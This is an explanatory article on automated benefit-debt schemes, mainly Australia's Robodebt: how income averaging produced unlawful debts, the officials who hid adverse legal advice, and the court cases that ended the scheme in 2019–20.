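# Automated benefit decisions that wrongly accused citizens: Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

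## How benefit agencies find overpayments and accuse claimants of fraud

In Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, public agencies demanded money from large numbers of benefit claimants or accused them of fraud, often wrongly. Under Robodebt, the Australian government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people between 2015 and 2019, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to detect fraud and wrongly accused about 40,000 unemployed people between 2013 and 2015, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the Dutch scandal, in which the tax administration falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare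 benefit fraud and which brought down the cabinet in 2021.

Benefit agencies routinely recover overpayments, and knowing how they normally do this makes the three cases easier to understand.

### Why overpayments happen

An overpayment is any benefit paid beyond what the person was legally entitled to, whoever caused it. Some overpayments are almost unavoidable. A means-tested benefit shrinks as the claimant's income rises, so the right amount depends on wages and costs that change through the year, and the agency usually has to pay before anyone knows them for certain. For example, a casual worker on call may have to guess next week's shifts.

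Australian income support is paid each fortnight according to what the person actually earned in that fortnight, so somebody with no work in March gets help in March, even after a good December. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints a passage in which Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission (a public inquiry) into Robodebt, called this the policy aim. Claimants must therefore report their earnings correctly every two weeks, and few of those who work earn a steady amount.

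In an article on Austaxpolicy, the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford used departmental data for 2010 to 2019 to measure how much recipients' incomes varied. Among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3 per cent of those on youth payments and around 5 per cent of those on Newstart, then the main unemployment payment, had a stable income over a financial year. Among those whose income varied, more than 90 per cent had periods when it differed from their own average by over A$100 a fortnight. About 783,000 people were on Newstart at the start of the 2015–16 financial year; some 500,000 more joined during the year, and 325,000 left.

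The Dutch tax administration pays childcare benefit in advance and works out each year's final entitlement afterwards. Parents have to return any surplus. Because the entitlement depends on family income, a parent who got a pay rise in the autumn can owe money without having made a mistake.

### Honest error, agency error and fraud

In the simplest case, a claimant misreports something or their circumstances change, and the agency asks them to repay the difference. A claimant can owe money even if nobody is at fault. Under section 1223 of Australia's Social Security Act, for example, a person who benefits from a payment they were not entitled to owes the Commonwealth a debt. The agency can also cause an overpayment by entering a wage wrongly or applying an outdated rate. It can in principle still reclaim the excess, though many countries, including Australia, have rules for waiving such a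 debt when the claimant took the money in good faith.

A fraud finding is an official decision that a claimant deliberately misled the agency, and it brings penalties beyond repayment. A gap between two income figures cannot establish fraud, because the same gap can appear whether the claimant lied or an employer reported the wrong dates.

Agencies can also penalise claimants for faults short of fraud. In *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, Glenn (2017), the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose office investigates complaints against federal agencies, reports that Australian officials could add a ten per cent "recovery fee" to a debt. Under the manual procedure, they could do so only if they were satisfied that the claimant had, without a reasonable excuse, refused or failed to provide income information, or knowingly or recklessly failed to declare income. The Dutch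 tax administration marked some parents who owed money with the label "deliberate intent or gross negligence". Amnesty International reports that those parents could no longer repay in instalments, which may harm a low-income family as much as the debt itself.

### Data matching

Benefit agencies cannot investigate every claim by hand, so they look for the ones most likely to be wrong. The standard method is data matching, which compares an agency's records with another body's to find discrepancies. Australia's welfare department began matching its files against employers' income reports to the tax office in 2004. Glenn describes the steps.

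Each year the department compiled a file of everyone who had received income support, with their names, dates of birth and past addresses. The tax office looked these people up and returned the income that they and their employers had reported. The department then cleaned the data, for example by ignoring mismatches caused only by a missing "Pty Ltd" in an employer's name. Finally, it applied selection rules based on factors such as the size of the discrepancy and how long the person had been on benefits. This left roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year, which the department classed as likely overpayments.

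A mismatch between tax and welfare records may make an overpayment likely, but it doesn't prove one. Suppose a woman in Australia earns A$30,000 between July and December, loses her job, and claims benefit from January to June, truthfully reporting no earnings. The Australian tax year runs from July to June, so the tax office has A$30,000 on record for a year in which the welfare department has no earnings recorded. Both records are correct, and the discrepancy is only a good reason to ask her when she earned the money.

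Matching can also create false discrepancies. According to the extracts in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, failures to match employers' names led Robodebt's online version to count the same earnings twice.

Glenn reports that about 20 per cent of cases under the automated system ended without a debt after contact with the claimant, which was consistent with the earlier manual process. The figure comes from the department's own outcomes and includes no outside check on the debts it did raise, so it cannot be used as an error rate for those debts. It does show that, even by the department's own reckoning, a sizeable minority of discrepancies had an innocent explanation.

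### The older manual check

Before 2015 the department investigated about 20,000 of these files a year, choosing those its risk rules ranked highest. A compliance officer contacted the claimant if something needed explaining. If an overpayment still looked possible, the officer sent a legal notice requiring payslips or other documents. If the claimant did not send these, or they did not settle the matter, the officer used statutory powers to get payroll records for each fortnight from the employer.

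The officer then entered the fortnightly figures into a calculation program and, if it showed an overpayment, raised a debt and considered whether the recovery fee applied. Departmental guidelines allowed the officer to spread an annual income figure evenly over the period (income averaging, the practice at the centre of Robodebt), but only after trying every possible way to get the real figures.

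This description of the old check comes from Glenn, who relied heavily on the department. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that an official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the same inquiry, but the deception concerned the legal advice on the new scheme. Holmes also describes the old check much as Glenn does.

Manual checking was slow. The department had enough staff to check 20,000 of the 300,000 discrepancies each year, so it left most of them alone. Supporters of automation could fairly point out that some of the people it didn't check surely owed money. But officers had already taken the cases with the largest gaps and the strongest signs of overpayment, so the remaining cases were weaker. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* reprints the view that the cases officers checked had probably yielded most of the recoverable money.

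### Software that decides and software that selects

In the manual process, computers matched the records, ranked the discrepancies and did the arithmetic, while an official decided whether the claimant owed anything. The distinction between processing a case and deciding it matters for all three cases. An automated decision is one with legal effect that software issues without an official judging the individual case. A risk model is software that scores cases to choose which ones officials check, but does not decide them.

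Amnesty International similarly distinguishes automated systems, in which no human takes part, from "semi-automated" ones, which often pick cases for human review. Its umbrella term, "algorithmic decision-making system", covers both and can easily obscure the difference between MiDAS and the Dutch software. MiDAS issued fraud findings, and Robodebt in its online form issued debts. The Dutch model, in use from 2013, scored applications for childcare benefit, and civil servants then investigated the parents with high scores.

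In practice, selecting a case for checking is less separate from deciding it than the definitions suggest. According to Amnesty International, when the Dutch model selected a parent, that parent's payments stopped immediately, so the selection itself cost the family money. An official who opens a file with a high score attached may also be inclined to agree with the score, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Human review means that an official who can change the outcome examines the individual case, rather than just signing off at the end of the process.

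### The burden of proof

The side that bears the burden of proof has to produce the evidence, and it loses if the evidence is missing, for example because payslips were lost or an employer closed. People applying for a benefit normally have to show that they qualify, while an agency that wants money back normally has to show that it is owed. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, a Federal Court judgment on Robodebt, Murphy (2021) called it fundamental that a debt have a proper basis in law before the state asserts it against a citizen. He pointed to the government's great advantage over claimants in resources and information.

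In a manual check, the officer could get the payroll records. Under Robodebt, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the department instead inferred from the discrepancy that a person had under-reported income, invited them to rebut the inference, and demanded repayment if they failed to do so or didn't respond. Some of the earnings were up to five years old, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

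Dutch officials asked parents for additional evidence that they were entitled to money many had long since spent on childcare. Parents who asked which document was missing often got no answer, according to Amnesty International. This made it hard for them to prove their entitlement.

### Appeals

A claimant who disagrees with a decision can usually start with an internal review, in which the agency reconsiders the case. In many countries, the claimant can then appeal to a tribunal, which is independent of the agency and can hear evidence and replace the decision with its own. Courts sit above the tribunal and mainly decide whether it applied the law correctly. In Australia, the tribunal was the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, with the Federal Court above it. In the Netherlands, the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State decides final appeals about childcare benefit.

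An appeal corrects an error only for the person who brings it. Glenn describes the case of "Ms C", who had studied and worked casual jobs in 2013. The department billed her for A$4,386.09. She asked for a reassessment on 2 November 2016 and later supplied payslips. On 9 December a debt collection agency demanded immediate payment of the full amount. In January an official reassessed the case manually and reduced the debt to A$507.55.

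A successful tribunal appeal may do little for other claimants. Beach notes that the Australian government continued Robodebt despite numerous tribunal decisions rejecting income averaging as a basis for a debt. Other claimants had little chance of learning about these rulings because the tribunal did not routinely publish its first-level social security decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish such decisions when they contain significant legal conclusions.

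### The three agencies

Australia's Department of Human Services, now Services Australia, paid income support through its Centrelink program: Newstart for the unemployed, Youth Allowance and Austudy mainly for young people and students, and Parenting Payment. A separate Department of Social Services was responsible for policy. "Robodebt" is a popular name for what Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* calls the "Income Compliance Program" and traces from a pilot in early 2015 through several renamed versions to late 2019.

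The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency pays benefits to people who have lost their jobs. Claimants qualify through their past wages and their reason for leaving the job, so the benefit is not means-tested in the usual sense, although earnings during a week of unemployment can still reduce that week's payment. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment in the state peaked at 15.3 per cent, and by 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. According to Carr, the state's auditor general found that the agency may have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had gone more than three years without collecting fraud penalties. The agency hired private vendors to build MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to verify eligibility and catch fraud.

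The Dutch tax administration has run the childcare benefit since its introduction in 2005. Parents qualify if they work or study and use registered childcare. The state reimburses up to 96 per cent of the cost for a low-income household and 33.3 per cent for a high-income one. The poorest parents therefore receive the largest advances for the same hours of care and face the largest bills when the administration reclaims the money.

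## Robodebt: how averaged annual income became debts

Robodebt started from the same discrepancies between tax and welfare records as the older manual check, but officers no longer got payroll records from employers to resolve them. If a claimant didn't reply or didn't supply earnings for each fortnight, the department used income averaging, which had previously been the officers' last resort.

### From tax record to debt notice

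The department had been storing its matched data since 2010–11, so it could reopen claims several years old, including those of people who had long since left the benefit system. Glenn describes how the online version handled a case in late 2016:

1. The department took the income that an employer had reported to the tax office, together with the dates of employment.
2. It wrote to the claimant, through the government's myGov website or by post to the last known address. It enclosed the tax office's figures and gave the claimant 21 days to go online and "confirm" them.
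3. If the claimant had not gone online within 14 days, the system sent a reminder.
4. If the reminder's deadline also passed, the system spread the income evenly over the dates of employment. For a full year, that meant dividing it by 26.
5. The system compared the result with what the claimant had declared and recalculated the benefit. If the claimant had received more than the recalculated amount, it sent a notice demanding the difference.

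The system also averaged the income of people who replied if they accepted the tax office's total, entered earnings for only some fortnights, or gave figures outside preset limits and could not back them up.

Accepting the total was an easy mistake because the total was often right. "Mr S", a casual security guard, told the Ombudsman's office that he had claimed Newstart in 2011–12 only for periods when he had no shifts. In October 2016 he went online and confirmed the tax office's figure, which was correct for the year. The next day he received a letter saying he owed A$3,777.43. After he supplied more detail about his earnings, the department reduced the debt to zero. Glenn found that the online system did not clearly explain averaging or the errors it could cause.

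### A worked example

For example, a person might earn A$26,000 between July and December, the first 13 fortnights of the Australian tax year, before the job ends. For the other 13 fortnights, the person draws Newstart and truthfully declares no earnings. But the employer's report to the tax office gives the whole year as the period of employment.

In 2016 a person on Newstart could earn A$104 a fortnight without losing any benefit. The payment fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned between A$104 and A$254, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. The consumer website YourLifeChoices lists the same thresholds in its guide to the following year's rates, *Newstart rates and thresholds 20 September* (2017).

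| | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight, July to December | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Income per fortnight, January to June | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Cut in Newstart per fortnight, January to June | A$0 | A$522.60 |
| Debt for the year | A$0 | A$6,793.80 |

To get the A$522.60, start with the averaged A$1,000. The first A$104 has no effect. The next A$150 costs the claimant 50 cents in the dollar, or A$75, and the remaining A$746 costs 60 cents in the dollar, or A$447.60. Over 13 fortnights this comes to A$6,793.80, all of it invented. The ten per cent recovery fee would add another A$679.38. (The calculation leaves out the Working Credit, a concession that lets people keep more of their benefit when they take up work.)

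The full rate for a single person without children was A$538.80 a fortnight from September 2017, according to YourLifeChoices. Under averaging, someone on that rate would owe back all but A$16.20 of each payment.

Payslips for only part of the year would not clear the debt, because the system spread the rest of the income over the remaining fortnights. If this person proved the A$12,000 earned in the first six fortnights, the system would spread the other A$14,000 over the remaining 20 at A$700 each, and the department would still claim A$4,453.80.

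The online system averaged income over the employment period the employer reported, which was not always the full year, so the result in this example depends on the employer's dates. If the employer had reported that the job ended in December, the system would have assigned A$2,000 to each of the first 13 fortnights and found no debt. But an employer could easily report a longer period than the person had worked. Glenn gives the example of a student who works two weeks in each holiday break and whose employer reports one continuous job from the first day to the last.

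Something similar to the example happened to Deanna Amato, who later brought a test case against the government. She had worked full-time for the first six months of a financial year, then claimed Austudy while she studied. In evidence reprinted by Austaxpolicy, she told the royal commission that the department had averaged her income over the whole year.

The department's own guidelines described this error, noting that averaging income from a part-year job over 12 months would give the wrong result if the person should have received the full benefit rate for the rest of the year.

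Averaging could also undercharge people. Suppose someone on Newstart earned A$1,000 every second fortnight and declared none of it. The true overpayment would be A$522.60 every four weeks. Averaging would treat the earnings as A$500 a fortnight and produce two overpayments of A$222.60, or A$445.20 in total. But it badly overcharged people who alternated between good wages and no work. Wages of A$2,000 in one fortnight could reduce a claimant's benefit for that fortnight only to zero. Averaging moved the excess earnings into fortnights when the person had earned nothing and was entitled to the full payment.

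### How much claimants' incomes varied

Averaging did harm because hardly any claimants earned steady wages. Peter Whiteford's *Report to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) found that only about one in twenty working recipients on Newstart had stable incomes, and a smaller share of those on youth payments. According to his summary on Austaxpolicy, the share was slightly higher on Parenting Payments, at between 5 and 10 per cent.

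More than 80 per cent of the people with variable incomes sometimes earned over A$200 a fortnight more or less than their average. Under the 60-cent taper, an error of A$200 in a fortnight's income changes the benefit by A$120.

Many people also received benefits for only part of the year. A person could earn wages in one half of the year and receive benefits in the other, as in the worked example.

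Governments had encouraged benefit recipients to take part-time and casual jobs. Whiteford counts more than 20 amendments to social security law since 1980 that had this aim. In 2014, around 53 per cent of all casual workers had pay that varied from one pay period to the next.

His figures show that the assumption behind averaging was false for almost everyone it could affect, but they do not give an error rate for Robodebt debts. A person with an uneven income may also have under-declared it, and an averaged debt can be close to the correct amount by chance. Of the 20 to 40 per cent of people on Newstart and Youth Allowance who had earnings while on benefit, the department reviewed those whose records disagreed, and they may differ from the rest.

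### Why the debts were unlawful

The Social Security Act 1991 based these payments on a person's income in each fortnight, and dividing their annual income by 26 does not show what they earned in any given fortnight.

In approving a settlement of the class action in 2021, Murphy declared that a debt decision was invalid if it met four conditions:

- The person's rate of payment depended on fortnightly income.
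- The government assumed that the person had earned more in a fortnight than they had reported.
- It reached that assumption by averaging tax office data over a longer period.
- It had no evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant amount, nor any other evidence for the assumption.

The last condition matters most. If an employer had confirmed that someone received the same salary every fortnight, the department could have worked out the fortnightly figure from the annual one. Without such evidence, its fortnightly figure was only a guess, which could not create a debt under section 1223.

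Under Murphy's declaration, a decision based only on averaged tax data was invalid whether a compliance officer or a computer did the averaging. Parliament had authorised automated decisions in section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999. In the programme's first version, compliance officers averaged the data by hand and used no other evidence, so those decisions were equally invalid.

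The government therefore acted unlawfully even when the averaged amount was about right. Someone who had been overpaid might still owe the money, but the department had to prove the debt from the person's earnings in each fortnight.

### Who had to find the payslips

The department could still legally demand records from employers and banks, but it left the work to claimants. In Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, the Senate inquiry into the online system said the department had largely outsourced checking tax data against fortnightly payments to the recipients. One recipient, whose evidence opens Parliament of Australia's *Challenging debts*, received an unexplained debt of A$3,154.11 and summed up the message as "Here's your debt; pay it or prove you don't owe it."

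Proving actual fortnightly earnings could mean finding payslips from six or seven years earlier, although the tax office asked people with simple tax affairs to keep records for only two years. Some employers had closed, changed payroll systems or paid in cash. In other cases the employer was a former partner, and the relationship had involved violence.

"Ms H" left a job in November 2010, when she moved house, and then claimed Newstart. Her employer's report to the tax office covered the whole of 2010–11. When she did not answer the first letter, the system averaged her income across the year, and she received a debt notice for A$5,874.53. She sent bank statements and an employment contract. The business had changed owners several times, and she could not get payslips. An official told her that without payslips and a separation certificate there was nothing she could do.

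The department already had a record that she had stopped work on 26 November 2010, because its staff had confirmed the date with her employer that December. Yet a compliance officer who looked at her case in November 2016 wrongly concluded that she had worked there all year. The debt was reduced to zero only in January 2017, when an official doing a second manual reassessment checked the earlier record.

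*The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) argues that many debts were "effectively uncontestable" because people without payslips had no evidence to offer. Glenn's cases suggest that this is slightly too strong. The department had always accepted bank statements when better evidence was unavailable, although some of its staff told callers otherwise. It cancelled the A$92.28 debt of one man, "Mr J", after he simply gave his earnings by phone, but he had already spent more than an hour and a half on calls to staff who could not explain the debt. A claimant's chances depended on persistence and on reaching an official who understood the system.

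Glenn also concluded that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department when it decided. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *AIAL OCI Speech and Paper* repeats this defence, but acknowledges that the department had changed how it found facts and the quality of the information it was prepared to rely on. That change undermines the defence. The department had less information because it had stopped asking employers for it, and an annual total, even when correctly averaged, is weak evidence of what someone earned in a given fortnight. Glenn thought it unfair to expect claimants to collect evidence from several years ago, and recommended that the department use its powers to obtain it for people who had tried and failed.

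### What each version automated

The programme ran under several names. Services Australia lists a pilot in early 2015, followed by the PAYG Manual Intervention Process (PAYG, or "pay as you go", is Australia's system of deducting tax from wages), the Online Compliance Intervention, Employment Income Confirmation, and Check and Update Past Income. Software took over much of the work only in 2016, with the Online Compliance Intervention.

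Staff handled the cases in the 2015 pilot. In the first stage, the department took 1,000 people from a random sample for 2010–11 and tested whether staff should average each person's earnings before the claimant rang or during the call. In the second, call-centre staff calculated debts for 1,600 people over the phone. The department found a debt in 69.6 per cent of cases, and the average debt was A$2,546.21. Only 40 per cent of people got in touch after the first letter, and half of those chose to go ahead with the tax office's figures.

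About 2 per cent appealed, below the department's normal rate. Internal reviewers had finished eight of the appeals by the time of the pilot's final report, changing the debt in five and setting it aside in two. Eight cases are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they were a reason not to take the low appeal rate as evidence that the debts were correct.

The department began the manual version of the scheme on 1 July 2015, eight weeks before that report was dated. Compliance officers still calculated each debt, but they no longer wrote to employers or sent claimants legal notices requiring documents. Instead, they sent claimants a letter asking them to ring within 21 days. If a claimant did not reply or gave an incomplete answer, the officer averaged the tax office's figures. Claimants who rang spoke to someone who could listen to their explanation and enter the right amounts. Averaging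 without other evidence was therefore routine before the department automated it.

The department tried the Online Compliance Intervention on about 1,000 cases in July 2016 and extended it widely from September, with some 783,000 reviews planned for the financial year. Software now sent the letters and reminders, averaged the income, calculated the debt and issued the notice. Murray and colleagues quote the royal commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts in this phase.

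Officers still reviewed answers that the system had flagged as errors, called people who said they had never worked for a listed employer, and recalculated debts when claimants produced new evidence. But claimants could also make their first request for a reassessment online. "Ms D" did so on 3 November 2016 and told the Ombudsman's office that she received a text message at 2 am the next day upholding the original decision. An officer later used her payslips to recalculate the debt, reducing it from A$2,203.24 to A$332.21.

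The online version also automated the recovery fee, including the judgement of whether the claimant had a reasonable excuse. Claimants saw a question about whether any "personal factors" had affected their ability to declare income correctly, and the system added the fee if they answered no or did not answer. The question came before they were told that they had a debt, so someone who believed they had declared everything properly would naturally answer no and be charged the fee.

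**Employment Income Confirmation.** In January 2017, after heavy public criticism, the department paused the online system to rework it. From February, it sent initial letters by registered post, gave people 28 days from receipt to respond and let them enter figures from bank statements. It passed cases to an officer when the claimant disputed any part of the assessment, and it stopped automatically adding the fee for people who responded. These changes helped people who engaged with the process, but the system still averaged annual income for those who did not.

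**Check and Update Past Income**, the last version, ran until late 2019. According to Services Australia, the programme as a whole used averaging to calculate debts when a difference between the two sets of records remained unexplained. Averaging therefore continued through each change of name and software, and ended only when the government stopped raising debts on that basis alone.

### Collecting the money

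Once the department had issued a debt, it could deduct repayments from the person's future benefits, take their tax refund or recover money from their bank account, as Beach describes. It also used private debt collectors. Some people who had moved house first heard of the matter when a collector demanded payment.

The department wrote to "Ms G" about her 2010–11 earnings on 29 September 2016 and sent the debt notice on 24 October, a few days before she gave birth. She emailed in November to ask for an explanation, and an officer tried once to reach her. On 2 December, just over two months after the first of these letters, the department automatically referred the debt of A$2,914.20 to a collection agency because she had not arranged to pay. After she supplied payslips, an officer reduced the debt to A$610.07. Before an official cut the debt of "Ms C", the student, to about a ninth, she had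 agreed to pay A$500 at once and A$80 a week after that.

A 2016 act also removed what had in effect been a six-year limit on court proceedings to recover old benefit debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended restoring the limit because it saw no reason to treat benefit recipients differently from other debtors.

According to Beach, the government recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 people, out of at least A$1.763 billion that it had unlawfully demanded. The demands averaged roughly A$4,070 for each of the 433,000 people billed, and those who paid lost about A$1,970 on average. Almost nine in ten of those billed lost money, although the government collected less than half of what it demanded.

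These totals cover debts without a proper legal basis, and they include an unknown amount that people would have owed on their real earnings. In six of the complaints that Glenn investigated, the debts came to A$20,597 at first and to A$1,717 after officers reassessed them. People with badly wrong debts were probably more likely to complain, so the same proportion cannot be assumed to apply to the whole programme. In 2017 the Ombudsman's office asked the department whether it had modelled how many debts averaging would overstate or understate, and the department replied that it had not.

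## Robodebt: how the scheme outlasted its warnings, and how it ended

In 2014, before the scheme began, staff at the Department of Human Services compared averaged debts with manually calculated ones. Just over 95 per cent of the averaged debts differed from the manual figure, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a guide to the royal commission's findings. This was a strong reason to reconsider the scheme, although the percentage does not show how much claimants stood to lose, because a difference of a few dollars counts the same as one of thousands.

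The government also had legal advice against averaging before Cabinet approved the scheme in March 2015. It did not stop until November 2019.

### The advice of 2014

The idea came from compliance staff at Human Services, who were under pressure to carry out more reviews. In June 2014 their branch wrote in a minute that legislation was no barrier because section 1068-G8 of the Social Security Act let the department average income, but the section allows averaging only in circumstances it lists. The two officials behind the idea were not lawyers, and Holmes, the royal commissioner, found no evidence that they knew at this stage that the plan was unlawful.

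The Department of Social Services, responsible for the legislation, heard about the plan at informal meetings in October 2014 and reacted badly. Its in-house lawyers advised that a debt based on "annual smoothing" might not be consistent with the Act. A policy adviser added that such a debt might be wrong.

The words "might not" left some room for argument, but there was much less by January 2015, when a Social Services manager emailed Serena Wilson, one of the department's deputy secretaries, and strongly advised against the plan. Wilson later agreed that the legal advice he described was "unequivocal".

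In response, Mark Withnell, the Human Services general manager in charge of the proposal, removed every reference to averaging and to the need for new legislation from a draft brief for the minister. The final version, dated 12 February, did warn that the plan would need legislative change, but a reader could easily miss that averaging was the reason. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, signed it on 20 February, agreeing that the two departments should develop the proposal and consider the changes to policy and law that it needed.

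### The Cabinet proposal

By 3 March, eleven days later, Human Services had drafted a proposal for Cabinet that left out the warning. It did not mention averaging or any legal risk, and it said that no legislation was required. It also said that the new approach would not change how officials assessed income or calculated overpayments, a claim Holmes found to be false. The package was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the income checks that became Robodebt. Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved it on 25 March 2015.

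The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that on 27 February Withnell told two Social Services officials that the revised plan would not involve averaging. He then deleted the references to averaging from the proposal and added the promise of no change. That gave Social Services an apparent reason to drop its objection.

The two inquiries reached different conclusions about how long the deception lasted. Holmes found no basis for concluding that one of those two officials knew averaging was still in the plan when it went to Cabinet. The anti-corruption commission concluded that both knew by 25 March and had accepted Human Services' argument that officers had always averaged income "as a last resort". But officers had previously done so after searching for the real figures, whereas under the plan income would be averaged after a person didn't answer a letter.

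### Warnings from inside

The 2015 pilot provided another reason to stop. Far fewer people had replied than assumed in the budget figures, so the department would be averaging the income of most of those it wrote to. Staff drafted a brief on the pilot for Kathryn Campbell, the department's secretary (its most senior official), but Withnell decided it should not go to her. Holmes could not tell whether Campbell had been told the results orally or whether her staff had been afraid to give her bad news.

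Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw that the new process did not collect the information she needed to investigate a discrepancy properly. In early 2016 she raised this with her supervisor and an internal help desk, and then with her director. In January 2017 she wrote to Campbell. Holmes found that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's concerns.

### The outcry of early 2017

Shortly before Christmas 2016, the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ. Many people complained, and newspapers began reporting on people given debts they did not owe. Holmes thought the scheme's unfairness, cruelty and probable illegality became apparent at the beginning of 2017, and that the government should then have abandoned or drastically changed it.

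Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, made some changes. Between February and August 2017 the department suspended averaging for people who had received a first letter but had not finished the review. It also added a manual step before it could issue an averaged debt. But Tudge would not reconsider averaging itself, or the requirement that claimants disprove the debt. He believed Cabinet's decision bound him, though Holmes pointed out that he could have taken the problem to a more senior minister.

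Tudge also answered individual claimants' complaints by using information about them in the media, which Holmes called an abuse of power. Campbell assured staff in an email that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts.

Human Services had still not obtained legal advice on averaging as the scheme used it. On 6 January its acting secretary, standing in for Campbell, asked for some. Holmes found that Campbell then told staff to stop working on the request because she feared the Ombudsman might learn the scheme was unlawful.

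Later that month Malisa Golightly, a deputy secretary, asked for legal support in an email that included the phrase "not scare the horses". Holmes concluded that she wanted the department's own lawyers, rather than outside ones, to confirm that averaging was lawful. The lawyers could find only weak arguments for it. Annette Musolino, the chief counsel, did not tell the executives this in writing or advise them to get an independent opinion.

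The department also hired the consultants PricewaterhouseCoopers, who wrote a critical report but never delivered it, though the department paid for it. Holmes blamed Campbell for this. The anti-corruption commission re-examined the question and thought it more likely that Golightly had made the decision without her.

### What the Ombudsman did not learn

The Ombudsman's investigation in early 2017 was probably the best opportunity to end the scheme. His staff met Social Services officials on 16 January, but the officials did not mention the 2014 advice or any doubt about the scheme's legality.

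Social Services then asked for a new opinion from one of the lawyers who had written the 2014 advice. This time she advised that the department could use averaging as a last resort. Holmes found that the new advice was wrong, that the lawyer probably knew it, and that a colleague had put pressure on her.

On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services for its legal advice on averaging. Officials prepared a reply with both opinions attached, but Wilson decided to leave out the earlier one. Meanwhile, Human Services had given the office the minute that Morrison signed in 2015, which referred to legislative change. Investigators asked Social Services to explain it.

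On 1 March Social Services finally gave the Ombudsman both opinions, in a single document, with a false explanation. It said that Human Services had adjusted the process in response to its concerns, and that the 2014 advice was about a different proposal. It withheld the instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that the proposal was the same.

Finn Pratt, the secretary of Social Services, then signed a letter stating that the scheme complied with the legislation. He did not know about the 2014 advice and had not checked. Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, gave the assurance substantial weight and published the letter with his report in April. For years afterwards, both departments defended the scheme by citing the report and the Social Services letter published with it. When Michael Keenan became minister for human services in December 2017, officials told him that the Ombudsman had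 endorsed the scheme's ability to calculate debts accurately.

The deception does not entirely excuse the Ombudsman's office, which could have compelled the departments to produce documents and had seen enough inconsistencies to justify doing so. The office also never obtained its own legal advice.

The office had another chance in 2019, when Glenn's successor, Michael Manthorpe, drafted a follow-up report with a section on legality. Renée Leon, by then secretary of Human Services, wrote to him on 8 March that the legal position was "not uncertain", and he took the section out. Less than three weeks later, government lawyers advised her department that a claimant challenging averaging in court had good prospects of success, but Leon did not correct what she had told Manthorpe.

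### Tribunal rulings that few people saw

Claimants had been winning at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal since 2016. The most important ruling came on 8 March 2017, while the Ombudsman was still investigating. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, decided that averaged tax data was not enough to prove an overpayment or create a debt. He ordered the department to recalculate the claimant's debt from fortnightly salary records, which it could demand from the employer.

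A Human Services lawyer reviewed the decision, found no legal error and advised that there were no grounds for appeal. The department therefore followed the ruling in that case but kept averaging in all the others. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran its internal reviews, told the royal commission that she had never read the decision, as The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports. She accepted that by not appealing, the department had in effect admitted that Carney was right.

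First-level rulings like this one went unpublished, but an appeal by either department would have made the case public, as The Canberra Times explains. When Social Services dropped an appeal against another ruling in 2018, officials noted in an internal memo that a hearing would have brought the question of illegality into the open and undermined the department's "whole approach".

Human Services argued that it could disregard these rulings because other tribunal members had decided differently. But it had not told those members about the rulings, or that it had chosen not to appeal, so it was partly responsible for the disagreement it relied on.

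Some of the criticism was public. In July 2017 the barrister Peter Hanks set out the legal case against the scheme at a conference, while a Human Services lawyer in the audience emailed summaries to Musolino. Musolino passed a summary to Campbell the same evening, and neither took it further. In April 2018 Carney published an article arguing that the debts lacked legal proof. Leon, who was new to the department, asked Musolino more than once whether the scheme was lawful, and Musolino told her that it was.

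Carney's article also worried officials at Social Services, who asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. The firm sent a draft in August 2018. Holmes thought the official who commissioned it must have realised it would be very awkward for Campbell, by then secretary of Social Services. The department paid the bill, never asked for a final version and did not tell its minister. The scheme could still carry on because the people who had seen the advice did nothing with it.

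In the three financial years from 2017–18, officials used averaging in 52 to 66 per cent of the debts they calculated. Under Employment Income Confirmation, the version of the scheme that ran from February 2017, about 48 per cent of people who received a first letter ended up without a debt.

### The court cases of 2019

The government could ignore a tribunal ruling more easily than a Federal Court judgment. In February 2019 a claimant named Masterton asked the court to review her debt, and five days later the department recalculated it. Holmes concluded that the department was trying to keep the court from ruling on averaging. The department took similar steps after Deanna Amato brought her case in June.

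In March government lawyers had recommended getting advice from a senior barrister, possibly the Solicitor-General, the government's second-ranking law officer. The department took five months to send the request. In an opinion that arrived on 24 September, the Solicitor-General advised that averaging in this way did not comply with the social security legislation. In October another barrister advised that the government had no arguable defence to Amato's claim.

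Leon waited until 29 October to tell Stuart Robert, the minister responsible. By her account he replied that "legal advice is just advice", though he did not recall the conversation. On 8 November he instructed her to stop using the tax data to raise debts, and on 19 November he announced that the department would no longer raise debts solely by averaging. Lawyers filed the class action the same day. The government conceded Amato's case and consented to the Federal Court's declaration that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. The scheme closed entirely on 30 June 2020.

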